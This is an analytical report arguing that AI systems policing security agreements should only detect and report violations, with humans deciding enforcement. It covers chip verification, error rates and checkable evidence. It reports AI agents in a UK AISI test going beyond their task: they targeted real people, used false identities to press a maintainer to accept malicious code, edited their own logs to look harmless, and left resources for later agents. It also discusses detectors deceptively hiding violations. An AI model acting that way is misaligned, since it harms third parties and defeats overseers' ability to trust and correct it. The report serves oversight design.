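# AI that only detects violations of security agreements, with enforcement left to people

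## The proposal and the problem it answers

States that sign a weapons agreement usually want a way to check whether the other parties are keeping it. This is usually called verification, and until now people have done most of it. Inspectors visit plants, analysts study satellite images, and governments compare one another's declarations. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take over much of this work because software can go through far more data than human inspectors can. The agreements may cover nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or AI itself, for instance by banning the training of models above a certain size.

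An AI system that monitors a security agreement can be designed as a detector or an enforcer. A detector looks for violations and reports them but has no power to act on them. An enforcer also imposes the consequences. When states use only a detector, a deciding body made up of people, such as a state, council or court, judges each report and chooses how to respond.

### From observation to sanction

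Suppose an agreement forbids large training runs, in which developers fit an AI model to data on thousands of specialised chips. Eight steps lie between the first trace of a forbidden run and a penalty.

1. Collecting data. Meters, cameras, chip inventories and site visits produce a record of what a data centre does.
2. Detecting. The detector compares the record with what the agreement allows and picks out what does not fit. It can err by raising a false alarm, which is a report of a violation that did not happen. It can also leave a missed violation, a real one that it does not report, through error or by design.
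3. Assembling evidence. The detector puts together the material behind its report. Ideally this is checkable evidence, whose truth people can establish without relying on the detector that produced it.
4. Checking. People test that evidence, for example by sending inspectors to count chips.
5. Attribution. Investigators establish who caused the anomaly, and whether it was a fault or deliberate.
6. Legal judgement. Lawyers or judges ask whether the conduct breaches the text of the agreement.
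7. Decision. The deciding body chooses a response, which may be none.
8. Action. Governments carry the response out, say by stopping chip deliveries.

A detector carries out steps 2 and 3 and may help with step 1, while an enforcer continues through the last step. This division of labour is old. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors report what they find to governments, which decide how to respond.

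Detecting violations depends on accurate evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who are accused of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the charges, the scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to replace servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A detector that relied on an inventory of those replicas would have found nothing wrong, however good its software.

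Residual trust is what people must still take on belief about the detector after they have made every available check. Testers can reduce it with a seeded test, in which they stage a violation to see whether the detector reports it. Warning time is the period between detection and the moment when the violator has secured the gain. If the deciding body needs longer than that, its response comes too late to prevent the gain. States can respond faster with a pre-agreed response, a consequence fixed in the agreement that follows a finding unless people stop it.

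### The case for machine enforcement, and its difficulty

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues in detail that the machine could do all eight steps. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and examines whether an institution run by such systems could hold to a goal indefinitely, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

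They argue that digital error correction can preserve a detailed statement of the goal without loss, and that copies in many places protect it from local accidents. Developers could design an AI system to pursue that goal more single-mindedly than most human officials, who also care about things like status or survival. They could also test the system in many simulated situations and perhaps read its reasoning directly. If long experience threatened to shift the system's goals, the institution could consult a fresh copy in the original state, or let many copies with slightly different histories vote. The authors think that such an institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, with enough surveillance to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution.

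These are mostly claims about what is feasible, and the paper says little about whether anyone would want it. The paper also warns that such an institution could be an existential risk if it held badly chosen values.

Another argument for machine enforcement is that it could make states' promises more credible. A state acts through its agents, and many of those agents may one day be AI systems. Two leading AI powers might like to stop racing each other and share the gains, but each has reason to fear that the other's systems will evade the agreement by concealing income or corrupting the tribunal that hears disputes. Each could more easily trust the other's promise if those systems were built to obey the agreement and a neutral party could inspect them. An AI enforcer would extend this idea from keeping one's own promises to punishing another state's breach. If it worked as intended, it would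 follow its fixed instructions and impose a costly sanction even when a government might hesitate.

That last condition is essential, but states have to give an enforcer power before they have seen it use that power, so they must trust it before anyone can verify that it is trustworthy. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that humanity knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people, and that the alignment problem, making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, is unsolved. It suggests that enough time and effort would probably produce a solution. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered a more modest measure, AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They judged it probably feasible for the systems of that time after a few years of research,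 but possibly extremely difficult for later ones.

Giving an AI enforcer an off switch does not solve the problem. An enforcer strong enough to punish a great power against its will is also strong enough to resist a great power that tries to turn it off. If states do keep effective control of the switch, a violator with enough influence can halt the punishment, so the threat is again only as credible as the governments behind it. An AI that only detects violations avoids this dilemma because it has no power that anyone would need to take back. People can examine its reports and discard mistaken ones if the evidence allows, but they must still trust it to report violations.

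Finnveden and his co-authors could reply that people may permanently lose control anyway if nobody solves alignment and developers keep building more numerous and more capable systems. Refusing to build enforcers would then not preserve human enforcement of agreements. This may well be right about the long run, but it does not help a government decide whether to give a particular machine, available now, the power to punish.

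### Current work on verifying AI agreements

Researchers who study how states could verify agreements on AI have mostly worked on the steps before enforcement. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". They place enforcement outside the scope of their study, which does not imply that they oppose giving machines a role in sanctions.

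Scher and Thiergart's discussion of large training runs shows what detection could involve. The verifier first has to locate the AI chips, in the near term through physical inspections and security cameras. Data centres then keep a register of what their chips have been doing. To check the register, the verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust, or classifies the work from outside measurements such as power consumption. Finally, the data centre must show that its unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call the overall task difficult, since a state can spread a covert run over many smaller sites and advances in algorithms make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. They also discuss an AI system, trusted by both parties, that could inspect secret material without disclosing it. This is close to the kind of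 detector this report covers, but they say it depends on favourable developments in AI technology.

Avellar and Grunewald separate detection from enforcement more explicitly. They set out ten mechanisms that the United States could introduce within about a year to check where exported AI chips are, who has them and what they are for. One estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers. The mechanisms, they write, are "designed to detect violations rather than enforce compliance on their own"; a suspected violation should lead to an investigation, and then to enforcement action if the investigation confirms it. For export controls, the means to investigate and enforce already exist, at least on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, can impose civil penalties, and the Department of Justice can prosecute. Avellar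 and Grunewald suggest that the same mechanisms could one day monitor international AI agreements, but an agreement between two great powers would have no such agency with authority over both.

### The proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention

The United States has proposed using AI to verify compliance with an existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no verification system, and negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. On 23 September 2025, in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025), President Trump announced an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

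Few details of the plan have been made public. In October 2025 the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it would lead efforts to strengthen the convention with modern tools. On 15 December it held a side event in Geneva, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI might contribute to "implementation, verification, and enforcement". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account on a disarmament blog by someone who attended, reports that neither the White House nor the State Department had released a document setting out the plan. At the event Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed uses of AI such as flagging worrying research, screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping states fill in their annual declarations. He did not mention verification until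 his final paragraph, and he did not connect it with AI.

Some specialists nevertheless saw an opportunity. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to spend less effort on the details of the proposal and to use the political opening. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes a system they might build. AI would compare declarations with publications, budgets and purchases, and flag oddities such as a laboratory that abruptly stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag. The state concerned would then receive a notification with reasons and have time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, members could turn to the consultations that Article V of the convention already provides. They could also still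 complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The AI would in effect serve only as a detector, and the article insists that it should be a support tool and never the arbiter of compliance.

The limited public data would be a serious weakness. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review piece, 74 of the 113 states that submitted declarations in the period covered by the treaty office's 2025 report kept theirs restricted. A system that learned only from public material would mostly scrutinise the states that had chosen to be open.

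The members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have no verification system into which AI could fit. They are still negotiating a mandate to discuss one. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, describes the negotiations in August 2026. Delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5% of the draft report, including most of the passage on what a future working group on compliance and verification might cover. The United States was raising questions about the words "legally-binding". When the session opened, the only working paper was from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities. The working group scheduled its last five days of negotiation for 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Because it decides by consensus, a single objection can block the whole text.

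### The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions

A more recent exchange between the United States and China concerns the other end of the sequence, the decision and the action. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The evidence for this understanding is Bessent's account, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes it. According to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), a declaration by Trump, Xi and President Putin did repeat that a nuclear war "must never be fought". The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as cited by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human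 control", which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer.

Bessent's own wording also varies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to "no major military operation" without a human being involved. An AI enforcer that decided by itself to answer a violation with a major attack would contradict both versions. An enforcer that only froze bank accounts or disabled chips might be consistent with both, since the understanding concerns military decisions. An AI that only detects violations is plainly compatible with it. It is still unclear how much a person must do to count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's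 recommendations.

Multilateral talks have not filled the gap. In the same week, a UN conference on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### A worked example

An invented agreement, with invented figures, illustrates the trade-offs. Two states ban undeclared AI training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, the total calculation a run performs. A detector reviews 400 data centres every month, or 4,800 reviews a year, and four of these reviews cover a real violation. The detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the reviews where the data centre has complied.

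Multiplying them out gives the results to expect in an average year:

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that cover a violation | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Reviews of compliant data centres | 48 | 4,748 | 4,796 |
| All reviews | 51.6 | 4,748.4 | 4,800 |

The deciding body receives roughly one report a week, and only about 7% of the reports (3.6 out of 51.6) concern a real violation. Violations are so rare that even a good detector, with a 1% error rate on thousands of reviews of compliant data centres, produces far more false reports than true ones. If errors in different months are independent, a data centre that complies all year still has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm.

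An enforcer with the same error rates that acted on every flag would impose about 48 unjust penalties a year, more than thirteen for each deserved one. Its designers could make it act only on stronger signals, but it would then let more violations through. With a detector, people can sort the 52 reports before anyone is penalized, though this takes time and requires evidence good enough to tell violations from false alarms. The example also assumes that the two states know the detector's error rates, which real states would not. They could learn how often it raises a false alarm by investigating each report, but the violations it misses would leave no report to investigate.

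## What must be trusted in an enforcer and in a detector

An enforcer needs at least six properties before states can safely rely on it. Suppose one polices the invented agreement and flags a data centre for an undeclared training run. It must detect violations accurately, so that it doesn't flag a run that never happened. It must interpret the rules soundly, for instance when a developer splits one large run into two that each stay under the limit. Its penalty must be proportionate, because a late declaration deserves a milder response than a hidden run. If the penalty means disabling chips or cutting off power, it must use force with restraint, above all when the accused state resists. It must resist capture, so that neither state, nor an outside hacker, can turn it against a rival. It must also accept correction when people find it has made a mistake.

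It is hard to make an enforcer that resists capture but still accepts correction. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would protect itself with loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else. Those defences would prevent a government from repairing the institution's instructions as well as from corrupting them. To stop its goals from drifting, the institution might keep its systems away from input that could change their values. An enforcer that avoided unfamiliar input would be a poor judge of new training methods, which an agreement on AI would have to deal with constantly.

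States need fewer of these properties from a detector, and fewer still if its reports come with checkable evidence:

| Property | Enforcer | Detector without checkable evidence | Detector with checkable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate detection | Needed | Needed | Needed only to avoid missed violations |
| Sound reading of the rules | Needed | Needed | Needed only to avoid missed violations |
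| Proportion | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Restraint in using force | Needed | Not needed while limits on access hold | Not needed while limits on access hold |
| Resistance to capture | Needed | Needed | Needed to avoid missed violations and leaks |
| Acceptance of correction | Needed | Not needed while limits on access hold | Not needed while limits on access hold |

A detector need not be trusted to respond proportionately, because people choose the response. It also need not be trusted to show restraint, because it has no force to use, or to accept correction, because people can ignore or replace it without its cooperation. The last two points hold only if the detector has no way to act other than reporting what it finds.

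If the detector provides no evidence that people can check, the deciding body receives only a verdict that a data centre broke the agreement, which it can either believe or set aside. It still controls the punishment but depends on the machine for the facts. Checkable evidence removes much of this dependence, but only for the violations that the detector reports. Lawyers reviewing those reports will notice if the detector interprets the rules too broadly, but they will never see conduct that it fails to report because it interprets the rules too narrowly.

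### Accusation and silence

A detector's report contains a specific claim, for example that a certain data centre exceeded the limit in March. People can examine checkable evidence for themselves, for example by counting chips. If the claim is false and the evidence is good enough to test it, checking will reveal this and people will drop the accusation. They do not need to know why the detector was wrong, because the same check would expose a false report whether it came from a software fault, a hacker or a hidden goal in the system.

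When the detector misses a violation, it produces no claim or evidence. People can still inspect the data centres it did not flag, but they must then do the searching they built the detector to do.

The difference arises because one instance is enough to show that someone broke the agreement, whereas showing that nobody did requires ruling out a violation at every site in every month. A detector could narrow the gap by also reporting on compliance, with evidence people could check that a data centre's declared work accounts for nearly all its chip-hours. But these reports would cover only the data centres the verifier knows about, and a state planning a secret run has good reason to use one the verifier doesn't know about.

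In the worked example, about one report in 14 concerns a real violation, compared with only one unflagged review in roughly 11,900. People can investigate all 52 reports in a year. If they also investigated 52 randomly chosen unflagged reviews a year, they could expect to find one missed violation about every 230 years. They can improve on this with seeded tests and better-targeted searches, but not by checking the reports more carefully.

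A detector's record on accusations is also weak evidence about the violations it doesn't report. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested checking a random sample of an AI system's answers to gain confidence in the rest, but he pointed out that a deceptive system could answer truthfully only where it expected that people could check. A detector could likewise make only true accusations for years while ignoring one state's violations. A state that hacked the detector would probably prefer this to a false accusation against its rival, which investigators could expose.

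### Side effects

A detector can also do harm even when all its reports are correct and it misses no violations. It may leak secrets, influence the people who read its reports, or act through any tools it has.

Leaks matter because verification requires access to things that states want to hide, such as how a developer trains its models or how a military laboratory is laid out. The size of the detector's output limits how much can leak. If the detector may only answer yes or no for each of its 4,800 reviews, it can send out at most 4,800 bits a year, which is 600 bytes, or about a hundred words of text. It could encode a secret in those answers only by giving wrong verdicts. But a yes or no gives people nothing to check. Evidence they could check, such as power records, images and chip counts, is far larger and may reveal what the data centre was working on. Designers therefore have to weigh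 the risk of leaks against the value of evidence.

A detector can subtly influence readers through which lapses it reports and when. Suppose it finds six minor lapses, three by each state, and reports only one state's lapses in the week before a vote on sanctions. Each report would pass a check, but together they would mislead. A fixed format and schedule leave less room for this than free text that the detector can send at any time.

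A detector's tools are harder to contain. It might query meters or run code to repeat part of a declared workload. A connection that lets it fetch a file may also let it send one, and a program that can test a control system may be able to change that system's settings.

### Oracles and sovereigns

Bostrom sorted possible superintelligent systems by what people let them do. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. A detector is close to an oracle that answers the same question about every data centre each month, and an enforcer that polices an agreement indefinitely is close to a sovereign.

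Bostrom did not think that these types differ much in what they ultimately make possible. Someone who wants what a genie could do can ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follow them. The types do differ in the precautions people can take. People can confine an oracle to a sealed machine with a narrow channel for its answers, but a sovereign has to act in the outside world to do its job.

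He also saw an advantage in sovereigns. An oracle gives great power to whoever operates it, but a sovereign could in principle favour nobody and resist attempts to corrupt it. A detector shares the oracle's drawback, because its operator sees both states' secrets and may be able to hold a report back. The states could reduce this danger by running the detector jointly and having it send every report to both of them at once, although this would not protect third countries if the two agreed to ignore a violation.

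The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a system which only answers questions needs no goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, quotes his argument. To give superintelligent answers, he wrote, an AI must plan how to acquire knowledge and pick the right answer from an enormous number of possible ones, which is already powerful optimisation towards a target. He argued that people overlook this because answering a simple question, such as what time it is, does not feel like pursuing a goal.

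The objection also applies to a detector. A system that hunts for hidden training runs has to decide where to look, and a very capable one might find that the best way to learn more is to get around the limits on its access. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against the claim that an oracle is safe because it wants nothing, but much weaker against the claim that an oracle is safer because it can do little. The reading-group guide distinguishes how far an AI pursues its own preferences from how far people have a continuing say in what it does. The case for a detector rests mainly on people having that say, so it could still be sound even if the machine turned out to have goals, provided that the limits hold.

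Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a system that only reports whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. Such a system might be safe, but nobody knows how to save the world with it. States that want to verify an agreement need less from a machine, because just knowing whether a data centre broke the limit is useful. But if a violator disguises a forbidden run as ordinary work, a detector may need broad knowledge of AI research to recognise it, and the more capable the detector is, the less its designers can assume about its behaviour.

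Armstrong (2013) concluded that oracles in general are strictly safer than AI systems free to act, but not particularly safe, because people can still be manipulated and may come to depend on them. Dependence on a detector would be especially damaging, because if states let their inspectorates decline when the detector seems reliable, they will have nobody left to check its evidence.

### Scientist AI

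In a more recent research programme, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues try to answer Yudkowsky's objection by building a predictor without goals, which they call Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers that concern them, so removing one should prevent most of those dangers. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could only give probabilities.

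The system would have two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by fit and simplicity. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories. If two theories fit equally well and only one implies a violation, the system should report the uncertainty instead of picking a theory. With the error rates in the worked example, a well-calibrated system would report about a 7% chance that a typical flag is a real violation. That probability is much more useful to a deciding body than the word "violation".

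*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety argument formally. Before training, the designers would separate what someone claimed from what is true. A state's declaration that its chips were idle in March would be recorded in the data as a statement that state made on a certain date, and the predictor would have to estimate whether the chips were idle. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects in the world. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this and that nothing in the training favours them.

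This is encouraging about scheming but leaves much of the treaty problem open. The proof covers harms that need many coordinated errors, but a missed violation may need only one. It does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also assumes that nobody has adversarially selected the training data. If a detector learned from records supplied by the states under inspection, those states would have the motive and the means to select them that way. The method for separating claims from facts is so far a list of requirements without a completed algorithm.

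*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a mathematical paper written with the help of an AI assistant, raises the objection most relevant to Scientist AI, which is that an oracle's output becomes a cause of the events it describes as soon as somebody acts on it. For example, if the oracle gives an 80% probability that state A will leave the agreement within a year, state B may prepare to leave and A may follow. If it gives 5%, both may stay. Either forecast could prove accurate, so a predictor that developers score against actual events could improve its score by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. The paper proposes returning a set of answers that treats the self-fulfilling values even-handedly.

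Bengio and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem in 2025. They suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect, and the later version of the design prevents the system's deployed answers from feeding back into its training. A simpler defence is also available for a detector. Restricting it to past conduct avoids most of the problem, because whether a data centre ran a forbidden job last March does not depend on what anyone reports about it now. The problem returns when governments ask the detector to forecast who will cheat next. It also returns if developers retrain the detector on which of its reports the deciding body upheld, because the training would then reward reports for persuading people, whether or not they were true.

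### Limits on access, not an assigned task

"Detector" could mean a system told to look for violations and do nothing else, or a system that cannot do anything else. The reductions in required trust shown in the table apply only to the second kind. Recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, show how much the two can differ.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, concerns a routine evaluation of hacking skills. Researchers gave AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, a challenge on a simulated network. They ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.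 In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

No agent broke out of its test environment. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools and had not expected them to use the connection against people. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or specifically told them not to. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", which recalls Bostrom's worry about a machine that fulfils a command in a way its owner never intended.

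The figures do not predict how often a treaty detector would misbehave, because AISI chose unusually permissive conditions and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Some instructions wrongly implied that there was no solution within the rules, although agents also went too far in runs where they had what they needed. It is unclear how far the agents believed that they were in a fictional test. The incident does show that assigning a system a task does little to keep it within that task when it has the means to go further. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

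One could instead try to certify that a model is safe before giving it access. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no such test can be right about every agent. For any procedure that examines an agent and always returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, it is possible to construct an agent that runs the procedure on itself and then makes a dangerous request if the verdict is "safe" and only harmless requests if it is "unsafe", so the verdict is wrong either way. This is a worst-case result about an agent built to defeat the test, so it does not make ordinary testing useless or show how often a test would fail in practice.

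A gate on the agent's requests removes the need for this prediction. If the gate passes only requests on a short approved list, it blocks the dangerous request whatever the test result was. People still have to draw up the list well and keep the gate free of flaws, but that is a smaller job than predicting everything an advanced model might do.

In the invented agreement, the detector might run on a sealed computer that receives copies of the data centres' records through a one-way link. Its only output would be a report in a fixed format, delivered to both states at once. It would have no internet connection. It would also have no write access to the log of its own activity, because in AISI's tests the agent behind the false identities edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. Operators would wipe the system's memory between reviews, since one of AISI's agents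 had left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Engineers from both states could inspect these arrangements without understanding how the model works.

Such limits make the detector less useful. It cannot follow a lead by requesting another satellite image or querying a supplier, so a person must decide whether to get the information and supply it. That takes time, and governments under pressure may be tempted to widen the detector's access after it misses something. The limits also do not make its judgements more accurate. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls, and a treaty detector would need both too.

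### When people follow every report

A critic may reply that none of this matters if the deciding body always does what the reports imply, because the detector would then determine who gets punished and people would only carry out the punishment. This is clearest when no person is involved. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and having other software carry out the answers. Likewise, a program that froze a state's assets whenever the detector's estimated probability of a violation passed 90% would make the whole system an enforcer, even if the detector were harmless by itself.

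The critic is still right about the immediate results when people decide the penalties. A deciding body that punished every data centre the detector flagged would impose just as many unjust penalties as an enforcer with the same error rates. Officials also have a reason to drift towards punishing every flagged data centre, because they will take the blame personally if they wrongly overrule the detector but can blame the detector if they wrongly follow it.

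People who change their minds can overrule a detector more easily than an enforcer. A government that has followed a hundred of a detector's reports can refuse to follow the next one, and the detector cannot impose a penalty itself. Stopping an enforcer may require its cooperation or the strength to overpower it. With a detector, people also control the size of the penalty, even when they accept every finding. These advantages shrink if the deciding body loses the staff and the habit of checking the findings.

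States can look for signs of this by counting how many reports the deciding body rejects. In the worked example, careful investigators should throw out about 48 of the 52 reports they receive each year. If they upheld 50, anyone who knew the detector's error rates could tell they were not really checking.

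## Evidence that people can check for themselves

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return every answer with a witness, a short proof that this particular answer is right. The user, or a small separate program called a checker, examines the question, answer and witness, and rejects the answer if the witness does not prove it. This lets people rely on an answer without relying on the program that gave it. The idea dates back at least to al-Khwarizmi's medieval book on algebra, which explained how to partly check a multiplication.

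Their introductory example concerns graphs, sets of points with lines joining some of them. The program must decide whether someone could colour every point red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the user cannot tell whether it is right. A certifying program that answers yes also returns a colouring, which the user can check by looking at both ends of each line. If it answers no, it returns an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines.

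Suppose five points, A to E, are joined in a ring by the lines A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A, and each point must be red or green, with no line joining two points of the same colour. If A is red, then B must be green, C red, D green and E red, but the line E–A then joins two red points. Starting with green only swaps the colours, so no colouring works for this ring or for any larger graph that contains it. A person could therefore check a claim that a graph with a million points cannot be coloured this way by confirming that it contains those five lines. If the line E–A is removed from the ring, the colouring above works, which proves that the remaining graph can be coloured.

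To find the witness, the program colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red and so on, and records which neighbour gave each point its colour. If a line has the same colour at both ends, the program traces the colours back from each end until the two trails meet. The trails and the line form the odd cycle. Users only have to understand why an odd cycle rules out a colouring, not how the program found it, so the check protects them against a badly written program and even a mistaken method.

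McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also prove that any program with a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying in a weak sense, though they call the construction artificial.

A detector has to determine whether a data centre kept to the agreement. It might answer that the data centre exceeded the limit in March, and the witness is the evidence for that answer that people can check. This differs from the graph problem in two ways. A checker for the graph problem receives the true graph, whereas a state can falsify its data centre's records. The graph problem also has a short proof for either answer, but a detector that reports no violation usually offers no proof that the data centre complied.

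### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about events in the world can rarely be checked as conclusively as an odd cycle. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much of an accusation would still stand if the detector that made it turned out to be hostile.

| Evidence, strongest first | Who checks it | Cost | How to forge it | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A location that people can inspect | Inspectors on site | High, and the host state may allow few visits | Clear the site or install replicas before the visit | Nothing about the detector; the inspectors and their access |
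| A physical sample split between laboratories | Two or more laboratories | High, with a wait for results | Swap or contaminate the sample before the split | Nothing about the detector; whoever handled the sample before the split |
| A computation that people can re-run | Engineers, on machines that both sides accept | Moderate if they re-run only a small part | Supply the records of a different, permitted computation | Nothing about the detector; the link between the records and the chips |
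| An authenticated sensor record | Anyone who can verify the sensor's digital signature | Low once the sensors are in place | Tamper with the sensor, feed it a false signal or steal its key | The sensor, and often the detector's reading of the record |
| A statistical judgement that nobody can reconstruct | Nobody; people can only test the detector on other cases | Low, as there is little to check | Corrupt the detector | The detector |

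Inspection comes first because once inspectors find undeclared chips in a building, it no longer matters why the detector sent them there. But states limit how many inspections they allow. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

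The detector in the invented agreement sends about 52 reports a year, so even seven visits would cover fewer than one report in seven. Investigators would have to start with checks that do not require a visit and save the visits for reports that those checks do not rule out. A visit may also prove little about a run that ended months ago, because the chips in a hall do not show what they calculated then.

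Split samples suit agreements on chemical and biological weapons, but not agreements on AI training, because a training run leaves no residue to sample. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, sends parts of the same sample to more than one approved laboratory, so that an error or a lie by one of them shows up as a disagreement between their results.

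Re-running a computation gives stronger evidence than a sensor record because it leaves less to interpret. A signed power record may prove that a data centre drew 50 megawatts throughout March without showing whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions. Re-running the work can show which it was, but only if the records used really came from the data centre's chips, so those records must be authenticated too.

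An AI's judgement is weak evidence if nobody can reconstruct how it was reached, but such judgements may be what advanced AI does best. A model that has studied millions of records might estimate a 95% chance of a hidden run from a pattern too faint for people to follow. People can measure how often such estimates are right in cases where they already know the truth, but a violator's data centre may not resemble those cases. The deciding body could still treat the judgement as a tip. If inspectors follow it and find undeclared chips, they can base their accusation on the chips alone.

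### A data centre that keeps its data at home

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft, 2026) describes how two rival states could combine sensor records and re-runs. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One state owns the data centre and the other wants evidence that it complies. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the inspected state wants to cheat, the inspecting state wants to steal AI models and customer data, and both have the best hackers in the world.

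The inspecting state first installs network taps, devices that copy the traffic on every link into or out of a group of AI chips. The taps are too simple to run software or interpret the traffic. They turn each batch of traffic into a hash, a short digital fingerprint. Anyone who holds the original data can recompute the hash, and altered data would give a different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

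At this stage, only signed hashes leave the building, and the inspecting state stores them. The inspected state keeps the original data and a log of what each stretch of traffic was.

A tap built by a rival could smuggle out the inspected state's secrets. A glass splitter therefore sends the inspected state a copy of everything the tap transmits, and the state recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The signal also passes through a relay that the inspected state controls. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back to remove anything hidden in the light itself. Another splitter lets the inspecting state check that the relay did not change the hashes.

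Both states have to trust the splitters and a few other parts that contain no digital logic, and engineers can examine these under a microscope. Neither state has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya doubts that rivals could ever do so, because researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

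The inspecting state can pick hashes at random at any later time and demand the data behind them. The inspected state cannot substitute innocent data, because it would not match the hashes. If a share *p* of the records is in breach and the inspecting state checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 checks, it has a 95% chance of catching a data centre with 1% of its records in breach. If the share is 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

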